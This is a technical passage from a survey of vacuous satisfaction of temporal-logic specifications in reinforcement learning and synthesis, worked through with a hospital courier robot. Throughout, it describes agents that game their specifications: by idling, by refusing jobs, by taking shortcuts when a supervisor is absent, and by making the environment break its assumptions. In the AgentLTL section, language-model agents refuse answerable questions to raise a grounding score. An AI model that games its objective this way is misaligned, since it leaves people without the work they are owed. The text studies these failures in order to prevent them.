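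Water Tank shows the opposite kind of invariance, because the controller has to switch its valve to keep the level within bounds. In the original design by Alshiekh and colleagues, water enters through an open valve at 1 to 2 litres per second and leaves the tank at no more than 1, so the level cannot fall while the valve is open or rise while it is closed. Sparse and shaped training both reached a satisfaction probability close to 1, and both had a V of 0 on the two switching clauses because of the tank's physics.

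### Failures to learn and conflicts with the task

In four environments, the main finding is whether agents learned to satisfy the formula at all. The table gives how many runs produced a policy that satisfies it with probability 1.

| Environment | Task reward | Sparse acceptance | Shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 grid with bombs | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 | 28 of 28 |
| 15×9 grid with a moving enemy | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
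| Absent Supervisor | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Whisky-and-Gold | 27 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

The two grids come from the work on shields by Alshiekh and colleagues. In both, the agent has to visit a series of coloured squares without hitting a wall. In the smaller grid, it must also move off a bomb after touching it for several steps in a row, and in the larger one it must get away from the enemy after coming close to it. Vacuity can't be measured for either rule in the unsuccessful agents, because V is undefined without successes. Agents trained with the sparse reward never found a satisfying policy in up to two million episodes, while those trained with the shaped reward needed at most 3,000. An engineer who had tried only the sparse reward might have concluded that the specification was impossible to satisfy.

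The sparse and task-reward agents in Absent Supervisor both stopped at a satisfaction probability of 0.5, but probably for different reasons. The sparse agents failed to learn a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 1, although one exists. Leike and colleagues' task reward subtracts one point per step and imposes no punishment when the supervisor is absent, so an agent maximises it by taking the shortcut in those episodes. Bacchiani lists both results under learnability, but the task-reward result looks more like a conflict between the task reward and the formula.

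If the failures are all in episodes without the supervisor, these agents have a V of 1, because every success would come from an episode in which the clause did not constrain them. A satisfaction probability of 0.5 might look like partial success, even though the agents would have failed in every episode where the clause applied.

In Whisky-and-Gold, an agent earns 50 points for reaching a gold coin and 5 for drinking whisky on the way. Drinking the whisky makes 90% of the agent's later actions exploratory, which makes the coin hard to reach. The best policy for the task reward avoids the whisky, and agents trained on that reward learned to do so with more training, so their 27 successes in 50 runs reflect slow learning. Formula-based rewards helped here by ruling out the whisky directly.

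In Safe Interruptibility, the task reward clearly conflicts with the formula, since pressing the forbidden button earns more reward. Agents that left the button alone succeeded only half the time because, in the original design by Leike and colleagues, the way to the goal passes through a tile that stops the agent with a 50% chance. Water Tank has a similar conflict, since the exact optimum for its task reward gives up some satisfaction of the formula for a higher return. Comparing the vacuity of the two kinds of policy wouldn't make sense in either case, since they don't succeed equally often.

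### Why weakening a clause is a poor causal test

V describes what a policy does but doesn't establish whether a clause caused that behaviour during training. Weakening the clause and training a new agent may not settle this, because the two agents can differ only in which policy they learned among those optimal for both the original and weakened formulas.

Some weakenings are also unsuitable for reasons that don't depend on training. Bacchiani screens them for several faults, which the courier's formula φ = G(accept → F deliver) ∧ G ¬collision can illustrate:

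- The weakened formula may coincide with another one. Replacing deliver with true makes the response clause always true, and so does replacing accept with false. Both leave G ¬collision, so a new agent trained on it can't reveal which of the two words mattered.
- The weakened formula may be equivalent to the original in that environment. If nothing in the building can collide with the robot, removing the safety clause changes nothing.
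- The weakened formula may reduce to a constant. A specification consisting only of G ¬collision becomes true on every trace once false replaces collision, so the new agent has no objective.

The screen also flags any part whose strengthening makes the whole formula false, such as goal in F goal.

Bacchiani applied the screen to 173 published specifications. Of these, 149 come from DeepLTL, by Jackermeier and Abate, and 24 are tasks from work on reward machines, which are automata that specify rewards. The formulas contain 4,526 occurrences of subformulas, with these results:

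| Result of the screen | Occurrences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened formula coincides with another | 3,482 | 77% |
| Strengthening makes the formula false | 1,297 | 29% |
| Passes the screen | 631 | 14% |

At least 884 occurrences have both of the first two faults, which is why the shares add up to more than 100%. No occurrence in the three files of DeepLTL formulas passed every check, so the 631 that did apparently come from the 24 reward-machine tasks. No default weakening in Bacchiani's own environments passed either.

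The 14% figure somewhat overstates the difficulty. In the courier's response clause, the weakenings of accept, deliver, F deliver and the whole implication all coincide, so the screen flags four occurrences. An engineer can still delete the whole clause and check whether that changes anything, but can't attribute the effect to one word inside it. The theorem about shared optimal policies is a more serious obstacle because it also applies to weakenings that pass the screen.

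The count also doesn't measure how many published specifications an agent could satisfy by avoiding a trigger. Jackermeier and Abate's examples are mostly instructions to reach, avoid or keep returning to coloured regions. One example, ¬blue U yellow, has no trigger to avoid because it requires the agent to reach yellow.

Bacchiani ran a control experiment in FrozenLake to show that training influence is measurable. It used two objectives that no policy can satisfy together, since one requires the agent to visit act and the other forbids it. Each is achievable on its own, and both allow the same task return. In all 50 runs for each objective, the agent learned to satisfy it.

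The comparison used the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is zero when two sets of samples come from the same distribution and grows as they diverge. Its squared value for the squares that the agents occupied was 0.618 (p = 0.0005), while differences between random seeds would rarely push it above 0.026. A difference was expected, because some agents were rewarded for visiting a square that others were forbidden to visit. This control shows that the method detects a strong effect. It does not show whether the reset clause itself influenced training, because the experiment addressed a different question that was easier to answer clearly.

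### Larger systems and other measurements

Exact calculation limits the audit to environments with a manageable number of states, but Bacchiani expects parts of it to work in larger ones. A program can still check a formula on each sampled trace, so V can be estimated from enough successful episodes. With 1,000 such episodes, a score of 0.7 would have a margin of error of about 0.03. The floor is harder to estimate because it depends on every possible policy. If an approximate search found a low-vacuity policy, that would prove the floor was no higher than that policy's score, but failing to find one would prove little.

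Other researchers have measured clause use without a floor or a matched group. *Pointwise-in-Time Explanation for Linear Temporal Logic Rules* labels each rule as active, satisfied, inactive or violated at every time step. A rule can be inactive because the agent has already fulfilled it or because its trigger hasn't occurred, as with "If raining, stop" in dry weather.

Brindise, Posada-Moreno and colleagues (2024), in *Pointwise-in-Time Diagnostics for Reinforcement Learning During Training and Runtime*, used these statuses to follow an agent through training. The agent earned rewards for collecting a key, opening a door and reaching a treasure chest, and the rule G(key → F open_door) served only as a diagnostic. They examined 25 traces at the 20th training iteration:

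- On 20 traces, the agent took the key but never opened the door, which violated the rule.
- On four, it never reached the key.
- On one, it took the key and opened the door.

The rule therefore held on five traces, or 20%, but vacuously on four of them, so V for open_door, in Bacchiani's terms, was 0.8. By iteration 40, the agent completed the sequence on 11 of 25 traces.

The satisfaction rate for this rule would have been a misleading measure of progress. An agent that couldn't yet find the key would have satisfied the rule every time. Learning to find the key lowered the rate, and it could rise again only once the agent learned to open the door. The agent still went for the key because it earned 50 points for getting it. If satisfying the rule had been the only reward, early training would have discouraged the agent from picking up the key.

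Brindise and colleagues also found that averages over successes can mislead. At iteration 32, the agent appeared to reach the treasure sooner, on average, than it opened the door, although the treasure lies behind the door. Only two of 100 traces reached the treasure, and both happened to be quick. V is also an average over successes, so the score of a policy that rarely succeeds can depend on a few unusual traces.

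Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, checked whether language-model agents based their answers on evidence. The agents had tools for listing and reading files, and each question asked where a function or class was defined in one of 16 Python repositories. The grounding rule required every file name, identifier and number in the final answer to appear in some tool's output. An answer that contains none of these, such as a refusal, satisfies the rule automatically.

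The researchers compared a default prompt with a strict one that told the model to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse. Across 1,917 traces, the results were:

| Model | Prompt | Grounded | Grounded and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Default | 51.8% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Strict | 54.7% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Default | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Strict | 3.7% | 0.3% |
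| Gemma-4-31B | Default | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Strict | 13.1% | 3.4% |

For Gemma, the strict prompt raised the share of grounded answers by 11.5 percentage points, but only 3.4 of those points came from correct answers. Elkoussy and Perez report that most of the gains for the two larger models came from refusals. The grounding rule accepted 20.9% of all answers, while a second language model, which judged whether the trace supported every claim in the answer, accepted 6.4%.

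The strict prompt allowed the refusals, and a refusal is better than an invented file path. But the models could have used their tools to find the answers, so refusing left the intended work undone. The grounding score alone can't distinguish a model that searches more carefully from one that gives up more often.

Elkoussy and Perez also trained a small model on a reward that gave half its weight to compliance with temporal rules and the rest to correct answers and similarity to a reference trace. On the full benchmark, average compliance rose from 0.56 to 0.78 and accuracy from 13% to 57%, so the model became more compliant without getting worse at the task. The training rules covered which tools to call and in what order but didn't include the grounding rule, so we don't know from this result whether a model rewarded for grounding would learn to refuse.

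## Building systems that must show the behaviour

Reactive synthesis automatically constructs a system from a temporal formula. An engineer states which propositions are inputs and which are outputs, and a tool searches for a system that satisfies the formula whatever inputs arrive. As in reinforcement learning, any system that satisfies the formula is acceptable, including one that does no useful work. Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019), in *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, point out that a specification that is too weak is harder to detect than one that is too strict. The tool reports when no system can satisfy a specification, but when many can, it returns one without identifying which of its features the specification required.

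### An arbiter that ignores requests

An arbiter shares a resource between clients. Bloem, Chockler and colleagues (2021), in *Vacuity in synthesis*, use one with two clients:

G(r₁ → F g₁) ∧ G(r₂ → F g₂) ∧ G ¬(g₁ ∧ g₂)

The clients control the requests r₁ and r₂, and the arbiter controls the grants g₁ and g₂. The smallest arbiter that satisfies the formula has two states and alternates between the two grants forever. Its grants don't depend on the requests, yet every request is eventually followed by a grant. The replacement test from model checking detects this vacuity. Replacing r₁ with true turns the first clause into GF g₁, which this arbiter also satisfies.

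The next arbiter their tool produces does respond to requests. It has a run on which client 1 eventually gets no more grants, and another on which client 2 eventually gets no more. Both runs are interesting witnesses, since they satisfy the formula but not its strengthening. This arbiter still needlessly keeps giving client 2 grants even if no client ever makes a request. With up to four states, the tool finds an arbiter that stops granting in that case too.

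Replacing the grants with false does not help here because the clients decide when to make requests, so every arbiter automatically has a witness for each grant. A courier, by contrast, can avoid having a witness for deliver by accepting nothing.

### Requiring a witness

Suppose an engineer wants to add to φ that the courier must accept a job on at least one of its possible runs. The clause F accept is too strong, because it demands a job on every run, including those without any offers. No other LTL formula works either, as three robots can show:

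- Robot A accepts jobs only on shifts that start in the rain.
- Robot B accepts jobs only on shifts that start dry.
- Robot C follows B's rule in the rain and A's rule when it is dry, so it never accepts anything.

A and B meet the requirement, but C doesn't. A system satisfies an LTL formula if every one of its runs does, and every run of C is also a run of A or B. So C satisfies any LTL formula that both A and B satisfy.

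Bloem and colleagues add the missing requirement with the quantifiers A ("on every run") and E ("on some run"):

A φ ∧ E ¬φ[ψ₁ ← ⊥] ∧ E ¬φ[ψ₂ ← ⊥] ∧ …

Here φ[ψ₁ ← ⊥] is the strengthening of φ for ψ₁. Each E clause, called an existential witness formula, requires at least one run that violates a particular strengthening. For the arbiter, the useful ones are E FG ¬g₁ and E FG ¬g₂. For the courier, the clause for deliver requires a run on which the robot accepts a job or collides. Since φ forbids collisions, the robot must accept a job on that run and then deliver, so the parked robot does not satisfy the clause.

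The tool finds such systems by bounded synthesis. This method fixes the number of states and uses a constraint solver to find the system's transitions and outputs, along with numbers that prove the system correct.

1. To check φ on every run, the tool builds a Büchi automaton that accepts the runs violating φ. It pairs the automaton's states with the system's states, and the solver assigns a number to each reachable pair.
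2. These numbers may never fall from one step to the next, and must rise after every accepting state. A violating run would visit accepting states infinitely often, so its numbers would have to rise forever. With finitely many pairs, that is impossible.
3. For each existential witness formula, the automaton accepts the wanted runs instead. The solver marks a path and numbers its pairs, and the numbers must fall at every step until the path reaches an accepting state.
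4. After an accepting state, the numbers may start again from any value. They can't fall forever, so the marked path must keep reaching accepting states, which makes it a wanted run.

If the solver finds no solution, the engineer can allow more states and try again. *Bounded Synthesis for Streett, Rabin, and CTL∗* (Khalimov and Bloem, 2017) extends the method to all of CTL*, in which engineers can nest such "every run" and "some run" requirements.

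### Ranking systems by vacuity

Requiring only one witness is a weak condition, so Bloem and colleagues also rank the systems that satisfy a formula. One system is strictly less vacuous than another if it produces a witness on every input sequence where the other does, for every witness formula, and on at least one input sequence where the other doesn't. The tool can start from an existing system and repeatedly search for a less vacuous one until none exists at the permitted size. *Synthesizing Non-Vacuous Systems* (Bloem, Chockler and colleagues, 2017), the first version of the work, leaves the user to decide when a system matches their intent.

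The ranking doesn't always have a single winner:

- **One best level.** For G(r → F g), the best systems eventually stop granting whenever requests stop. No correct system can stop granting on any other input sequence. Several different systems can share this first place.
- **Incomparable systems.** Take (r → X g₁) ∧ (r → X g₂) ∧ X(g₁ ∨ g₂). If no request arrives at the first step, the system must still give one of the grants at the second. Withholding g₁ provides a witness for the first rule and withholding g₂ provides one for the second, but the system can't withhold both.
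- **An endless chain.** The formula (G r) → (F g) requires a grant if the request stays on forever. The useful witness is a run without any grant. A system can wait k steps to see whether the request goes away, and waiting k + 1 steps gives it one more witness. The improvements never end.

In the last example, a less vacuous system is just a slower one. The courier example is stranger. If the robot can safely deliver everything it accepts, then a robot that accepts the first offer and parks permanently is strictly less vacuous than one that accepts every offer. Both accept a job on every input sequence that contains an offer, so they tie on the witness formula for deliver. The witness formula for accept requires a run on which deliveries eventually stop. The first robot's deliveries stop on every input sequence, but the second robot's stop only if the offers do.

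This happens because the ranking treats responses without triggers as waste. That makes sense for an arbiter, whose triggers come from outside. An engineer who ranked couriers would have to leave out the witness formula for accept, and the two robots would then tie.

### Restoring deleted clauses

Bloem and colleagues tested whether less vacuous systems are closer to what engineers want. They took complete specifications of three arbiters, deleted some clauses and ran the tool on the remaining ones.

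| Arbiter | What the deleted clauses prevented | Rounds until the full specification held |
|---|---|---|
| "Next": grants at the step after a request | Grants without a request | 3 |
| "Full": grants eventually | Unnecessary grants | 4 |
| "Pnueli": holds a grant while the request lasts | Grants that never end | 1 |

In all three cases, the tool found a system that also satisfied the deleted clauses, although Bloem and colleagues stress that this isn't guaranteed. All the deleted clauses limited unnecessary grants, which the ranking penalises, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would recover a different kind of missing clause, such as a deadline.

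The extra requirements also slow the search down. On 164 benchmark specifications with a one-hour limit, ordinary bounded synthesis found a system for 85. Requiring witnesses made the tool time out on three of these. It took up to twice as long on 24, two to three times as long on 11, three to 17 times as long on 23, and 20 to 1,000 times as long on 21. It was slightly faster on the remaining three.

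Engineers could instead write the missing clauses by hand, but they are easy to get wrong. Kress-Gazit and Torfah suggest replacing the arbiter's response clauses with G(r₁ ↔ F g₁) and G(r₂ ↔ F g₂), so that grants come only with requests. Taken literally, no arbiter can satisfy these formulas. If client 1 makes no request at the first step, the first formula forbids any grant to client 1 from then on, but a request at the second step would require one.

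### Making the environment break its assumptions

Many specifications for synthesis have the form Ass → Gua, where the system must provide guarantees if its environment meets assumptions. The assumptions together act as a trigger for the guarantees, so the system may be able to satisfy the specification by preventing an assumption from being met. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a coach who promises to win a match if no player gets injured, and who can keep the promise by injuring a player.

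Their formal example is

(GF r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g)

where p W q means that p holds until q does, or forever if q never comes. The client is assumed to keep making requests, but to wait for a grant before asking again. In return, the system must grant each request at the next step. A system that never grants anything satisfies the formula. After the first request, the client can only ask again too early or never ask again, and either breaks an assumption.

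The standard algorithm for GR(1), the fragment of LTL in which Maoz and Shalom looked for vacuity, includes a partial remedy. It requires the system to keep its safety guarantees for at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. This rules out the trick above, because the system would miss the first grant before the client had done anything wrong. But if the guarantee is G(r → F g), which sets no deadline, the system can again succeed by withholding all grants, because no finite delay breaks the guarantee.

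An existential witness formula could require one run on which the assumptions hold. That would exclude a system that never grants anything, but a system could still force its environment to violate the assumptions on all other runs.

### Leaving the environment a way to succeed

In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) require that at every point of every run, the environment still has some way to continue that satisfies its liveness assumptions. They call a system that meets this requirement non-conflicting.

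One example is a maze with three columns and two rows. A robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. A moving obstacle is assumed to keep visiting the other two corners, and walls force both of them through the middle column. Standard synthesis produced a robot that parks either in the obstacle's lower left corner or in the middle passage, so the obstacle can no longer complete its rounds. This violates the assumption, so the specification holds even though the robot no longer visits its own corners. The non-conflicting robot waits for the obstacle to pass, and both keep visiting their corners.

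If the environment meets its assumptions whenever the system leaves it a way to do so, a non-conflicting solution ensures that both the assumptions and the guarantees hold. As with the courier that must accept on some run, no rewriting of the LTL formula can express the requirement, because it concerns the runs that remain possible and not just the one that happens. Majumdar and colleagues therefore change the algorithm. In the worst case, the number of steps still grows with the square of the number of states, as in ordinary GR(1) synthesis, but the measured costs were higher:

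| Maze | Standard synthesis | Non-conflicting synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| 2 rows | 10 states, under 1 s | 46 states, under 1 s |
| 20 rows | 64 states, 21 s | 5,799 states, 201 s |
| 20 rows, obstacle too agile to block | 3,926 states, 37 s | 6,000 states, 163 s |

In the first two rows, the standard solutions are small because they win by blocking the obstacle. The last row is a fairer comparison because both methods had to solve the actual task. In that row, the non-conflicting solution was about 1.5 times as large as the standard one and took about four times as long to find.

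The definition also assumes a very flexible environment. Suppose the obstacle must return to the lower left to recharge before it can go to the upper right. The robot may leave open only the direct route, which the definition counts as a way to succeed even though this obstacle can't use it.

Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer (2015), in *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis*, rank systems by how they cooperate with their environment. One of their examples is a flight stabiliser that must prevent jitter as long as the pilot's steering is well behaved. The stabiliser could satisfy this specification by adding forces that provoke the pilot into steering badly. At the highest level of their hierarchy, the system enforces both the assumptions and the guarantees. At a lower level, it enforces the guarantees whenever the assumptions hold (Ass → Gua) and always leaves the environment a way to satisfy both.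 Lower still, it can't enforce the guarantees even if the assumptions hold, but it keeps open a continuation on which both hold.

Combining such requirements gives 128 possibilities, which reduce to 15 distinct levels, one of them trivial. The method builds a system that achieves the highest level it can enforce and moves to a higher one if the environment's behaviour later allows it. The method covers all of LTL, but its worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, as it is for ordinary LTL synthesis.

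### Assumptions that the system can't break

Another approach is to repair the specification before synthesis so that it is well-separated, meaning that the system cannot force its environment to break the assumptions. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* describes a closely related condition, assumption compatibility, in which the environment can satisfy the assumptions whatever the system does. An engineer can test for this by swapping the roles of system and environment and checking whether the assumptions are realizable. The request example fails the test because a client that never gets a grant can't meet both assumptions.

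A specification that passes can go to an ordinary synthesis tool, so the extra cost is one more realizability check. The condition is strong, however, and an engineer may have to rewrite natural assumptions to meet it. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, show how delicate the choice can be. In their example, every request must eventually get a grant, but a cancel signal forbids a grant at the next step. No system can satisfy this if the environment sends cancel forever. Two assumptions that would fix it are:

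- G ¬cancel, which the environment can satisfy by never cancelling. A system built on this assumption would simply ignore the cancel signal.
- G(req → X F(¬cancel ∨ grant)), which requires the environment to stop cancelling only while a request is waiting. This is much closer to what an engineer would want.

Chatterjee and colleagues compute assumptions automatically and ensure that the environment can satisfy them by itself. They aim for assumptions that are as weak as possible, but show that there is sometimes no unique weakest one.

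None of these remedies helps with the courier's φ, which contains no assumptions about the environment. The parked robot doesn't restrict what the environment can do, so it counts as non-conflicting. A specification can only rule it out with a requirement on the robot's own behaviour, such as the existential witness formula for deliver.

### From synthesis to learning

These synthesis methods use a full description of the transitions of the system they build, and they assume the environment can choose any input. A learned policy is often random, and its engineers may have no model of the environment. Requiring only that some run show the behaviour is then a much weaker condition. A policy that keeps exploring gives every action a positive probability, so a courier that accepts a job on one shift in a million satisfies the witness requirement. A useful requirement has to set a minimum frequency,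 which makes it a constraint on the learned policy. Checking a low minimum takes many episodes, because a small sample may contain no accepted jobs.

Non-conflictingness weakens in the same way. The courier from the earlier example gets a job on 80% of shifts if it waits near the wards and on 10% if it waits in the basement. If its specification assumes that the dispatch system keeps assigning jobs, a robot that waits in the basement is non-conflicting because it never makes that assumption impossible to satisfy. But it still avoids seven-eighths of the work it would get near the wards.

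The incentive to break assumptions carries over in full. A learner that maximises the probability of Ass → Gua loses only when the assumptions hold and the guarantees fail. Consider two robots:

| Robot | Assumptions hold | Guarantees hold when assumptions do | Probability of Ass → Gua |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 90% of shifts | 95% | 0.955 |
| Obstructive | 10% of shifts | 60% | 0.960 |

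The obstructive robot scores higher even though it is much worse at its job. Reporting the first two columns separately reveals the problem. Training on the second column alone would be risky, because a robot could let the assumptions hold only on easy shifts.

The role-swapping test has a rough equivalent for learning agents. Before training an agent on the real task, an engineer can reward it for breaking the specification's assumptions. If the agent succeeds, the specification needs repair, and the engineer has a recording of how the agent did it. If it fails, a better learner might still succeed. A synthesis tool with a complete model could determine whether the assumptions can be broken at all.

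The ranking by vacuity requires an evaluator to compare two systems on identical inputs. A simulator makes this possible by replaying the same job offers to two courier robots, provided the offers don't depend on what the robots do. The evaluator can then count the shifts on which only one robot accepted a job. On a hospital ward, the two robots would meet different offers, so the evaluator could compare only their average rates.

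## Writing specifications that force the work to be done

The parked courier satisfies φ = G(accept → F deliver) ∧ G ¬collision because neither clause requires it to accept a job. An engineer can add that requirement or change how training scores policies. Each remedy excludes some idle behaviour, but most also create a new way to satisfy the specification without doing what its author wanted.

Suppose again that the courier completes 95% of the jobs it accepts and collides on the rest. Jobs are independent, parking is safe, and ten offers arrive per shift.

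### Requiring one job

The simplest addition is F accept, "the robot accepts a job at some point". Combined with φ, it also requires a delivery, because under φ the robot must deliver any job it accepts. The parked robot now fails the specification on every shift. Each further job multiplies P_sat by 0.95, so the best policy takes exactly one job and then parks, with a P_sat of 0.95.

The robot also chooses which job to take, so it will pick the easiest. If a shift brings no offers, the robot fails the specification whatever it does. The clause F offer → F accept is satisfied on such shifts, but it makes offer a new trigger, and a robot might satisfy the clause by avoiding offers, for example by waiting in the basement.

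Hardware engineers have a similar pair of operators in PSL and SVA, two standard languages for hardware properties. Eisner and Fisman explain in *Temporal Logic Made Practical* that these languages express conditional requirements with "suffix implication", which requires the rest of the trace to satisfy a formula whenever the trace so far matches a pattern. The dual operator requires at least one such match after which the rest of the trace satisfies the formula. For the courier, the dual amounts to F(accept ∧ F deliver). This is too weak on its own, since a robot could deliver its first parcel and keep the next nine. The engineer therefore needs the dual to require at least one job and suffix implication to require delivery for every job accepted.

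### When requiring the trigger backfires

Requiring the trigger to occur makes no sense for a rule such as G(fire → F extinguish). Suppose fires break out by themselves on 1% of shifts, and the robot can put out 95% of fires. If the engineer adds F fire, a robot that never starts a fire satisfies the specification on 0.95% of shifts, while a robot that starts a fire on every shift without one satisfies it on 95%.

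As with the earlier alarm rule, the formula doesn't show whether the trigger is wanted, so someone has to mark which triggers to require.

Hardware engineers can avoid this problem by checking the trigger separately. An SVA cover property describes a sequence of events, and the tool searches for a run that contains it. An engineer might cover "accept, then later deliver" and learn that no run of the parked robot contains it. The specification stays the same, so the robot isn't rewarded for starting fires. But a cover property is only a diagnostic and doesn't make a learner do anything.

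### Patterns in published catalogues

Engineers don't have to invent such clauses, because researchers have published catalogues of common requirements with a template formula for each. The best-known catalogue is by Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (1999), who also sorted 555 specifications from at least 35 sources by pattern. Some of the results were:

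| Pattern | Requirement | Specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Q follows every P | 245 |
| Universality | P always holds | 119 |
| Absence | P never occurs | 85 |
| Existence | P occurs | 26 |
| Bounded existence | P occurs a set number of times | 1 |

F accept is an existence requirement, meaning that accept must hold at some point in the run. In the survey by Dwyer and colleagues, only 12 of the 26 existence specifications applied to the whole run. The others applied within a scope, such as "between Q and R", and Dwyer and colleagues note that a specification is true if the events that mark its scope never occur. "Between leaving the dock and returning to it, the robot delivers" is therefore true of a robot that never leaves the dock. Another 13 specifications required something to happen infinitely often, and the survey counted these under universality.

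Many of these specifications describe protocols and operating systems, whose triggers often come from outside.

Catalogues for robots rely more on unconditional requirements. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) derived 22 patterns from 245 requirements in robotics papers, and these patterns could express 1,154 of 1,251 existing specifications. The "visit" pattern requires a formula such as F ward for each place on a list, and "patrolling" requires GF ward. A robot that stays in its dock violates both. But "visit" doesn't require a delivery, so a courier could satisfy it by driving to the ward with nothing on board.

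Both catalogues remain in use. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) takes its templates from them but omits the reaction pattern from its catalogue for one of two robots. *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions* (2025) looks for further patterns specific to space robots.

### Requiring several jobs

To stop the courier from parking after one job, an engineer can set a quota. "At least three" is

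F(accept ∧ X F(accept ∧ X F accept))

Menghi and colleagues give this template for a robot that must enter a place at least three times. Read literally, the template counts time steps, so a robot that enters once and stays for three steps satisfies it. Similarly, if `accept` stays true for three steps while the courier confirms one job, that job meets the whole quota. `accept` should therefore be true for only one step per job.

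The table shows the best policy for φ with each addition.

| Added requirement | Best policy | P_sat |
|---|---|---|
| None | Refuse everything | 1 |
| At least one job | Take exactly one | 0.95 |
| At least three jobs | Take exactly three | 0.857 |
| At least ten jobs | Take all ten | 0.599 |
| GF accept, on an endless shift | All policies tie | 0 |

The last row is the patrolling pattern applied to jobs. If a robot keeps accepting jobs forever, with a 5% risk of collision on each, it will eventually collide with probability 1. If it stops accepting them, it violates GF accept. Every policy therefore has a P_sat of 0, even if reliability improves to 99.9%, and a courier that makes 1,000 deliveries before its first collision scores the same as one that never leaves its dock.

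If the robot loses parcels instead of having collisions, the result depends on how the parcels are labelled. φ has a single proposition for deliveries, so each delivery makes up for all earlier losses, and a courier that keeps working has a P_sat of 1 however many parcels it loses. If each parcel has its own propositions, acceptᵢ and deliverᵢ, losing one parcel permanently violates the specification, and P_sat is 0 again. Neither version can express that a 5% loss rate is acceptable.

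Rewarding progress before the failure can break the tie, as the eventual discounting of Voloshin and colleagues does. With a discount factor of 0.99 and one accepting visit per completed job, the working courier receives about 16% of the maximum, and the parked one receives nothing.

On finite traces, GF accept means only that the robot accepts a job on the last step. It then has no time left to deliver, so no policy can satisfy the specification unless the robot can accept and deliver in the same step.

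### Scenarios that force the trigger

An engineer can force the trigger, as Bacchiani advises, for example by starting some shifts with a parcel already on board. On those shifts, P_sat equals the robot's success rate, so the robot can score better only by delivering more reliably. This method also suits the fire rule, because a tester can start the fire in a simulator and the robot gets no credit for starting one.

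Forced scenarios teach the robot to deliver parcels but not to accept jobs. Suppose half of all training shifts start with a parcel on board, and the other half bring one offer that the robot may refuse. If 95% of deliveries satisfy the specification and every refusal does, a robot that always refuses has a P_sat of 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.975, while one that always accepts has 0.95. The policy that maximizes P_sat therefore delivers the parcels already on board and refuses every offer.

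The hospital can remove this option by assigning jobs automatically, as long as the robot can't influence how many it gets. Bacchiani doesn't test whether training on such scenarios reduces vacuity.

### Forbidding an early stop

If the robot can end its own shift, the clause (¬stop) U deliver requires it to make a delivery before it stops. The operator has to be strong until (U), because a robot that neither stops nor delivers would satisfy the clause with weak until (W).

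Under strong until, a robot whose sensors fail before it has delivered anything can't stop without violating the clause. An engineer might therefore write (¬stop) U (deliver ∨ fault). But if the robot can cause a fault, for instance by draining its battery, it can again end the shift without delivering anything.

The engineer must also decide what a fault means for parcels already on board. Eisner and Fisman compare two ways of writing such an exception, which differ when a reset comes between a trigger and its response. Suppose every parcel must arrive exactly three steps after the robot accepts it, and the robot breaks down one step after accepting one. With weak until, the rule applies to parcels accepted before the fault, so this one must still arrive on time, whereas with the reset operator the fault cancels the obligation. A broken robot may be unable to meet the first version, while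 the second rewards a robot for breaking down whenever a delivery is going badly.

Even without faults, the clause requires only one delivery, after which the robot can stop at once.

### Deadlines

A deadline, such as "deliver within 30 steps of accepting", stops a courier on an endless shift from carrying a parcel around forever. Plain LTL has no clock, so even a three-step deadline takes nested operators:

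deliver ∨ X(deliver ∨ X(deliver ∨ X deliver))

PSL and SVA have repetition operators that shorten such formulas.

A deadline on the response makes accepting a job less attractive. Suppose the robot completes 95% of its jobs eventually but only 80% within 30 steps. With the deadline, accepting one job gives a P_sat of 0.80, while refusing still gives 1. If the engineer adds a reward for each timely delivery, it must exceed a quarter of the reward for satisfying φ to make accepting the better choice, compared with a nineteenth without the deadline.

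A deadline on the work itself rules out idleness. "At least one delivery in every 100 steps" requires ten deliveries on a 1,000-step shift. But it has the same drawbacks as a quota, and also encourages the robot to rush and to choose short journeys.

### A minimum rate of work

Instead of requiring a job on every shift, an engineer can maximise P_sat for φ on condition that the robot accepts a job on at least a given share of shifts:

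maximise P_sat(π, φ), subject to P(F accept) ≥ c

This excludes a courier that works on only one shift in a million, even though such a courier would satisfy a cover property or an existential witness formula. It also allows some shifts without offers. With one offer per shift and c = 0.9, the robot accepts 90% of its offers and P_sat is 1 − 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.955.

The robot can still choose which 10% to refuse. Suppose 80% of parcels are light and 20% are heavy, with the same success rates as before (99% and 60%). At c = 0.8 the robot accepts every light parcel and no heavy ones, for a P_sat of 0.992. At c = 0.9 it also accepts half of the heavy ones, and P_sat falls to 0.952. A hospital that needs its heavy parcels delivered would have to set a separate minimum for them.

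Aksaray and colleagues have trained agents under the constraint that they satisfy a formula with a minimum probability, but using such a constraint to force a trigger to occur appears to be untested.

### Scoring the response only when the trigger occurs

As in process mining, an engineer can leave out the empty shifts and use the probability that φ holds given that the robot accepted a job.

With light and heavy parcels and one offer per shift, the possible objectives compare as follows:

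| Policy | φ | φ, given an accepted job | φ ∧ F accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 1 | Undefined | 0 |
| Accepts one light parcel per 1,000 shifts | 0.99999 | 0.99 | 0.00099 |
| Accepts every light parcel | 0.992 | 0.99 | 0.792 |
| Accepts everything | 0.912 | 0.912 | 0.912 |

The conditional score gives the same value to a robot that accepts every light parcel and one that accepts a single light parcel per 1,000 shifts. It also penalises a robot that attempts heavy parcels. An engineer who used only this score would get a robot that refuses almost all work instead of all of it.

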